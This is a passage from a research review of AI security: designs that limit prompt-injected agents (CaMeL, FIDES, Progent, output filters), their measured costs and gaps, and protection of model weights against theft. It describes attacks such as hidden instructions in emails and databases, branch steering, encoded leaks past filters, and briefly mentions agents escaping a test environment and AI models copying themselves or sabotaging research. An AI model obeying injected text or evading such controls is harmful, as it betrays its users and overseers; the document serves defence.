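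The copying of Claude depended most on AI, because only a machine-learning model can be trained on another model's answers, though the false accounts involved were ordinary fraud.

None of the public accounts of these cases mentions prompt injection, poisoned training data or a backdoor in a model. Attackers may not need such methods while stolen passwords work so well, or they may have used these methods without being noticed. Even the March attack, which used conventional malware, was discovered because the attackers made a mistake.

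Both attacks on LiteLLM were preventable. Aqua Security knew in March that someone had stolen its token, and LiteLLM knew in May that it had published its master key. Both companies responded, but neither made sure that the attacker could no longer get in.

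## Trials of system designs that limit a hijacked agent

Training and detectors make a model obey attackers less often, but adaptive attackers still got past most of these defences. Some designers therefore assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and they put the protection in ordinary software around it. The simplest version, the rule David C relays, takes away an assistant's privileges while it reads a stranger's email. More elaborate designs try to keep most of that safety while letting the assistant do its job.

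### How CaMeL works

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a gap they found in this design and CaMeL, the system they built to close it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the system with examples from email.

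Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send Dana the contract she requested in her last email. With CaMeL, the assistant would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives only the employee's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches Dana's last email, finds the contract's name and Dana's address in it, fetches the contract and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, so the privileged model never sees the text.
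3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the contract's name and the address.
4. The interpreter labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the employee.

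Suppose Dana's email quotes a message in which an attacker has hidden instructions to forward the whole archive. The instructions have no effect, because the program has no step that does this and the quarantined model cannot add one. This protection is called control-flow integrity.

The attacker could instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Dana's. The program would then run as planned and send the contract to the attacker. Willison's original design had this gap. CaMeL can close it because it labels the address as coming from an email, and a rule can require the employee to approve any such recipient. The labels also help if the attacker substitutes the name of the payroll file, since Dana isn't permitted to read that file. They would not stop the assistant from sending Dana the wrong contract if she is allowed to read both contracts.

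### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent.

CaMeL did much worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in areas such as shopping and code hosting. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites results in which no attacks succeeded, but CaMeL also completed no tasks with any model. CaMeL writes its program before it sees any data, which is a handicap when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. It also needs detailed rules for each set of tools, which is why *AutoDojo* left it out of its own tests on *AgentDyn*.

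Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the program must allow for every pop-up and error. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The agents' programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program was fallback steps that did not run. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading commercial models.

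CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on professional tasks that several agents share. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Attacks that CaMeL leaves open

Outside text cannot add steps to CaMeL's program, but it can influence which of the planned steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's program included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, can catch some of these attacks, but Foerster and colleagues designed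 others to get around both checks.

A program's choice of steps can also leak information. Suppose the program loads a supplier's web page only if a confidential contract is worth more than a million euros. The supplier can learn whether it is by checking for a visit to the page. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's labels can miss such a leak when the program skips a step, because the skipped step never labels anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that labels that track data but not the choices based on it do not protect every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap. Each choice reveals only one bit, but a program that repeats such a choice many times could reveal more.

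CaMeL is not designed to prevent harm that consists only of text, such as the assistant quoting a false account number from a planted document. It also labels everything the user types as trusted, so if an attacker persuades an employee to paste in some text, CaMeL treats that text as the user's request.

The protection can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original programs, but the coordinator put the summary into its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an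 outsider.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends requests and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any request that contains output from a tool. Each of the five models faced 949 attacks. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. However, these were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general robustness. The same caution applies to multi-CaMeL's result, although its separation of requests from data is a better reason for confidence than its score.

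### Labels that let an agent change its plan

CaMeL uses information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks actions that would mix or release it improperly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that takes the same approach but chooses one step at a time, so it can react to what it finds. FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables. The planning model may look inside a variable, but the software then treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks sensitive actions.

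FIDES gives each value two labels. One marks the value as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. The other lists who may read the value. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both can read the result:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

One rule allows a sensitive action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. A company can apply either rule or both to each tool.

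Many requests depend on what an email says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if somebody asks for one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model that reads the email to answering yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but a yes or no cannot instruct the planner to forward the archive. A second query extracts the date and time and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. The attacker could still create a false meeting.

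Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without this yes-or-no feature. Using GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed the following shares of tasks:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

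The average was 84% without checks, 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

When Costa and colleagues added attacks, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against any agent with checks. But they had labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company would have to choose its labels without knowing where the next attack will come from. The result shows that the checks work when the data is labelled correctly, but not whether companies can do that labelling.

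### Fewer questions for the user

FIDES can ask a person to approve an action that breaks its rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a successor, PRUDENTIA, to reduce these requests. It tells the planning model what the rules are, so the model can look for a plan that follows them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. For example, if an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

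On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every sensitive action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals in total for its completed tasks, and FIDES needed about 37. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks in that test, which explains a small part of the difference.

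Endorsing an email is riskier than approving a single action, because if the email hides an eleventh task, one careless endorsement lets the agent carry it out without asking again. The experiment could not measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals and assumed that people would stop any malicious action.

### The three-part rule

A company can also apply a much simpler rule, that no agent should have access to private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside at the same time. Willison calls this combination, which was behind EchoLeak, the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft of data through a hidden instruction. For instance, the mail assistant could read outside mail and search the archive, but only write drafts for the employee to send.

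The main objection is that many useful tasks need all three. An assistant that answers customers, for example, has to read their messages, look up their contracts and reply. The table above gives some idea of how much such a rule could reduce task completion. The ordinary agent with checks follows a similar rule, which bars it from most sensitive actions once it has read untrusted text, and its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Travel tasks were unaffected because most of the tools they need stay available as long as no confidential data leaks.

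The rule also covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete files or pay a false invoice doesn't need it to send private data anywhere. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent can communicate with the outside. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot sent data out by displaying an image.

Splitting the work between agents may not help either. In the experiment with the job applicants, one agent could read the database and another could contact outsiders. Neither could do both, but together they still leaked the data. Memory kept between sessions could create the same link if an agent reads untrusted text in one session and sends mail in another.

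FIDES's rule about permitted readers is less strict. It lets an agent with all three kinds of access send a contract to a customer who is permitted to read it, but stops the agent from sending it to anyone else. However, somebody has to maintain the list of permitted readers for every document.

### Sandboxes and limited permissions

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm, but sandboxes can fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment before the Hugging Face break-in. Even a perfect sandbox has to let an agent use the tools its work requires, so the mail assistant could still send a contract to the wrong person.

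A system called Progent applies least privilege to an agent's tools by checking the name and arguments of every tool call against rules for the current task. A language model writes the rules, but ordinary software enforces them. Progent's designers reported that it cut the share of attacks that succeeded in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

*Adaptive Evaluation*, by a company that develops security tools for agents, repeated the test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then disguised the attacker's goal as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would rewrite the rules to allow it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded. This result is encouraging, but the researchers tried only one handwritten template, and its milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey.

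With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. On office tasks, Progent cut the completion rate from 56.3% to 28.5%, even though none of the attacks had worked without it. A larger model might write better rules.

### Why human approval wears out

Most designs leave the hard cases to a person. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Willison notes that this affects even cautious people and cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

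Real attacks may also be rare among these requests. At the rates assumed earlier for the mail assistant, staff who had to approve every sensitive action would see about 500 harmless requests a day and at most five malicious ones.

A malicious request may also look harmless. Truong-Le and colleagues note that a hijacked agent can give misleading reasons for an action or divide it into several innocent-looking steps. A request is easier to judge if it shows facts that the attacker cannot change. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the design of the screen to future work. Their experiments show that information-flow control can reduce the number of questions, but they do not show how often people answer correctly.

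### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

A company can also check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks and found that only those with an output filter leaked nothing. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

The target was a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, including a login token. The attacker was the chatbot's user, so this was direct injection. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. In each round, the attacking model wrote ten messages, and a program scored the replies. The attacker then rewrote the most successful messages, studied how the chatbot had responded and tried new strategies.

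A reply scored 0.3 for each secret it contained, 0.1 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each sequence of at least seven words copied from the system prompt. Without any defence, the attacker had the complete prompt by round 9. The others lasted as follows:

| Defence | Rounds until a reply scored at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
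| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these combined | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |

Short tests would have been misleading, because the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked no more than a phrase after 25 rounds. When it later failed, its score jumped from near zero to above 0.9 in a single round.

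The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with the other defences, and none of the 15,000 attacks produced a leak. This result does not rule out disguised leaks, because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact text. A reply that spelled a secret backwards would pass the filter and also score zero. The attacker built on messages that scored well, so the scores did not steer it toward such replies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrased or encoded leaks would escape both the filter and the scoring program.

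The set-up with everything except the filter also did better than the headline result suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no leak scored more than 0.1. Revealing a single secret in plain form scores 0.3, so the chatbot never did that.

The screen for users' messages was the first defence to fail, even though it also ran outside the model. It had to recognise every possible way of asking for the secrets, while the output filter only had to look for a short, known text.

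### From known secrets to open-ended harm

An output filter is therefore most useful when a company can list exactly what must not leave. The mail company could block its own passwords and access keys with a filter, although an attacker might get the model to encode them. It is safer to keep such secrets out of the model's input, as Deep and colleagues recommend. Separate software can log in to a service for the assistant, so the model has no password to reveal.

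A filter that looks for known secrets would miss most harm from a hijacked assistant, because most of that harm does not involve a fixed piece of text. The assistant could summarise a confidential contract in new words, delete a message or leave a deadline out of a summary. A second model could judge whether an answer is harmful, but attackers can try to fool that model too. Ball and colleagues proved that no efficient filter can work in some cases where the harm is very hard to recognise.

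Exact checks can still prevent some open-ended attacks if they list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The company could let the assistant prepare payments only to account numbers in its verified supplier records, so a false invoice naming another account would fail however persuasive it was. Shayoni and colleagues' check against official approval records works this way. Such a check needs a reliable record and an action with precise details, such as an account number or a recipient. It can't verify that a summary is fair, because no comparable record lists what a fair summary should contain.

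### How many defences anyone has tested

The review by Truong-Le and colleagues shows how incomplete the evidence is. They collected 660 pairs, each linking a defence to an attack it was supposed to address. For 382 of the pairs, or 58%, nobody had evaluated the defence against that attack. The other 278 received the following ratings:

- strong protection: 32
- partial protection: 107
- limited protection: 139

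A strong rating means that the defence addressed the attack's basic mechanism and that the attack rarely succeeded under the test conditions. Many of those tests used fixed attacks, so some of the 32 might do worse against adaptive attackers. The 382 untested pairs could include both good and bad defences.

Most research has gone into preventing or detecting attacks. Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 247 were meant to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Only 48 limited the damage, a category that includes sandboxes, least privilege and human approval. Another 14 repaired what an attacker had changed, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory. The two people who sorted the safeguards agreed on the type in 69% of the cases they could compare before resolving their differences, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

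Only two of the 452 concerned recovery, which includes cancelling stolen credentials, warning others who may be affected and keeping records for investigators. Truong-Le and colleagues consider recovery especially important for poisoned memories, malicious add-ons and backdoors, because these can remain after their original source is removed and spread to other systems.

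## Expert judgement, standards and surveys on protecting models and data centres

A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights the way a company can cancel a stolen password, and the thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. There are hardly any public measurements of how well AI laboratories withstand skilled thieves, so most advice on protecting weights comes from expert judgement.

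### How RAND drew up its levels

The advice that developers cite most is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. With their help, they listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials
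- breaking the access control system
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI, such as model extraction
- eavesdropping, side channels and reaching isolated networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

RAND included an attack method if there was public evidence of its use, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret. Outsiders cannot check the secret cases, but leaving them out would probably have understated what states can do, since several national security experts told RAND that most advanced state attacks never become public.

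The experts then rated how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. The published scores roughly summarise their opinions. Eight methods looked infeasible for the three weaker types of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. They also agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

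### The attackers each level must withstand

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should stop. A follow-up report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduces the definitions:

| Level | Attackers | Comparable effort | Maximum budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
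| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

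Insiders have less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they are in the third group because they start with access. A laboratory that has reached only SL2 has therefore not prepared for them, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

Each level adds to the measures of the level below it. SL1 consists of ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers and pays outsiders to test its security. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them. SL4 requires hardware limits on outgoing data, and SL5 requires a completely isolated network for weights not in production use. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

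Even a system that meets its security level may fail. SL4 should stop "most" standard state operations, but the most capable states can each run more than 100 of these a year. If a system stopped 95% of them and the attempts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded.

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore better read as informed plans than as tested methods. They also cover only the theft of weights, so a laboratory could reach SL5 and still sell a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

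### Newer work on the highest level

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could build an SL5 data centre with proven technology, but only for running trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also depends on limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would find it hard to work within these limits.

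Training and research are harder to protect because staff constantly change the software. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for protecting both. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from leading laboratories. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

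Under the draft, the laboratory's whole development network has no connection to the outside. Within it, the most valuable weights are kept in "weight enclaves", which run only approved and signed code. Each enclave must be in a single building. Large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements may not be achievable. For example, the draft calls for screening all outside data for poisoning, but they say current detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

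### What the laboratories say they have reached

In a talk published by FAR.AI in May 2025, a co-leader of the task force estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps doing some of SL4. The speaker stressed that no laboratory states this publicly, and the estimate is now a year and a half old.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it has applied its "ASL-3" safeguards since May 2025, at reasonable cost. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, which also covers misuse, so applying these safeguards does not mean that Anthropic has reached RAND's similarly named SL3. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends SL4 to the industry.

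Google has adopted a standard it calls Security Level 2+ for models with dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company judge its security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Under that rule, a developer with weak security could still comply if all its competitors' security were equally weak.

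### Fewer ways in and a narrow way out

Every person or program that can read the weights gives an attacker another target. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a laboratory cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. An interface that lets researchers run experiments on a model without access to its weights would resolve part of the disagreement. A stolen employee account would then let an intruder use the model but not copy it.

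A limit on outgoing data works even if the intruder has already reached the weights. Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps the amount that can leave, so the minimum time for a theft is:

time = size of the weights ÷ daily limit

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. Stealing them would take at least 200 days, during which somebody might notice. But if the thief compressed the weights to 1/32 of their size, as in the calculation by Brown and colleagues, the theft would take about six days. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful.

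The limit also depends on the model's legitimate output being much smaller than its weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by deleting the model's private reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought the limits would be very effective and barely affect normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm normal work.

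### Signed software and models

To sign a model, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If someone has altered the weights on a download site or a host's disk, the check fails. The same method protects programs, and an enclave that runs only signed code would block an intruder's own tools.

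A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the signing process approved the file, so a model that an insider backdoored before signing would still have one. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the project's own build system signed the malicious release. At SL4, RAND therefore also requires all software to meet the third level of SLSA, a set of rules for secure building. Among other things, these rules keep the signing keys away from the build steps.

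SafeTensors and similar formats keep a model file from running code, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights, so users also need a trustworthy source.

### Hardware that hides the weights from its operator

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the computer can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this with protections built into the chip:

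1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key.
2. The chip uses it to sign a statement about its hardware and the software it is running, called an attestation.
3. The owner of the weights checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if everything is in order.
4. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts anything it passes to the rest of the machine.

A dishonest administrator at the hosting company would then see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but in 2024 they did not think it was ready for production use.

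Current chips still have security gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, so a flaw in one can expose the other. The researchers also warn that an attacker may be able to extract a model's weights by combining several permitted operations. One remedy is to allow only programs verified to be safe both alone and in combination.

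In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the main processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's device cost about $50 and redirected the processor to the wrong memory locations. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the encrypted data instead. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same location in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys.

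TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers recovered keys that sign attestations, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. They showed that this also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors, because that protection depends on the main processor's attestation.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products generally do not cover such attacks. This limit is reasonable if the owner of the weights also guards the building, but it is serious for a developer that rents machines, because confidential computing is meant to keep out the host's staff, among others. The attacks do not help an intruder who can reach the machine only over the internet.

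### Insiders and the arrest at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged them with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive discussions about the company's technology. The charge is unproven, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgement.

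Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. OpenAI staff found the recorder around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer had no permission to enter it. On 5 October, security staff found a similar device in an unattended bag, next to the engineer's wallet and identity card.

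OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). A microphone could not capture terabytes of weights, but it could capture an idea for training a better model, which may take only a few sentences to explain. A limit on outgoing data would not help against this kind of theft.

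With the help of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect such ideas. They list 44 ways to steal them, including six they added specifically for ideas, such as getting an employee to talk or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal secrets by accident at conferences or social events. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting former employees.

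The main defence is to divide information so that few people know everything. The SL5 draft also sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring as sensitivity rises. It requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights. Companies cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

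An AI model can also be an insider if it has access to the laboratory's systems and tries to copy itself or sabotage research. The draft mentions this risk but contains no measures specific to it. Anthropic has set a goal of keeping central records of its critical development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

### What the law requires

Binding rules set general duties and leave the choice of measures largely to the developer. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to resist attempts to change their behaviour. It covers data poisoning, altered models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The recruiter's system that scores CVs would fall under this rule, but the mail assistant probably would not. Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone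 it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2025, another part of the act, which matters more for weights, has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The act does not name a RAND level, so what counts as "adequate" is open to dispute. Anthropic notes that California and New York have also passed laws that require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

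Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that a stricter directive issued in June gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous known flaws. Even that may be too slow, since attackers exploited one flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours.

### Standards that remain advice

The best-known standards and guides are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them:

- NIST's attack taxonomy, in its 2025 edition, gives defenders common names for attacks and lists known countermeasures with their limits.
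- NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025.
- The European standards body ETSI has a baseline standard, EN 304 223, with 13 principles that run from a system's design to its disposal.
- OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, published a 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents. The first is an attacker changing the agent's goal, and others include misused tools and excessive privileges.

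None of these was written mainly for the data centres that hold model weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, found no security standard specific to AI data centres. Drafts are now appearing. In July 2026, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) set out threats, gaps and basic recommendations for public comment. The agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) that month also listed a RAND standard for SL3, the task force's SL5 requirements and a framework from a US government AI centre.

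Until such work is finished, developers can use general standards. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises them to protect unreleased weights with NIST's cybersecurity framework or NIST's controls for high-impact systems.

### What surveys say about actual practice

Surveys provide more information about ordinary companies than about leading laboratories. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had experienced one. Among those that reported an AI breach, 97% said they had lacked proper access controls for AI.

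The last figure covers only about 78 organisations. The sample also excludes companies without a breach, so it cannot show whether better access controls would have prevented a breach. The 8% figure may be more informative, because a covert attack would leave many victims unsure whether they had been attacked.

In an older study, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on the models themselves, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small and the study predates today's chatbots. Both studies rely on what organisations say about themselves, which may differ from what a tester would find.

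### Whether developers can afford strong security

There is little dispute about the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to impose a minimal burden and the third to leave a laboratory recognisable as a company. At the top two levels, they expect restrictions on travel, communication and collaboration to change how a laboratory works. Researchers who cannot freely discuss their results may make slower progress.

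A laboratory that accepts these costs alone may fall behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because losing its position would itself be bad for safety in its view. The argument has some force, but any laboratory can use it to justify waiting for the others. A rule binding all laboratories would remove that excuse in the countries it covers.

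Governments could also offer incentives for strong security. IFP, a US think tank, proposes faster electricity grid connections for data centres with strong security and flexible power use. For a developer short of power, an earlier connection could be worth more than the cost of the security.

Anthropic is looking for cheaper security methods. In April 2026, it announced that it had started several "moonshot" research projects, after setting a goal of finding unconventional ways to reach unprecedented security. It has not yet shown that the projects will reduce the cost.

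Time may be a tighter limit than money. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, which is also the earliest year their task force hopes laboratories can reach SL5. Secure buildings and new chips take years to plan, so a laboratory that waits until it has models this valuable will be too late. Laboratories can order the buildings and chips now and postpone the most disruptive restrictions on staff until they are needed.
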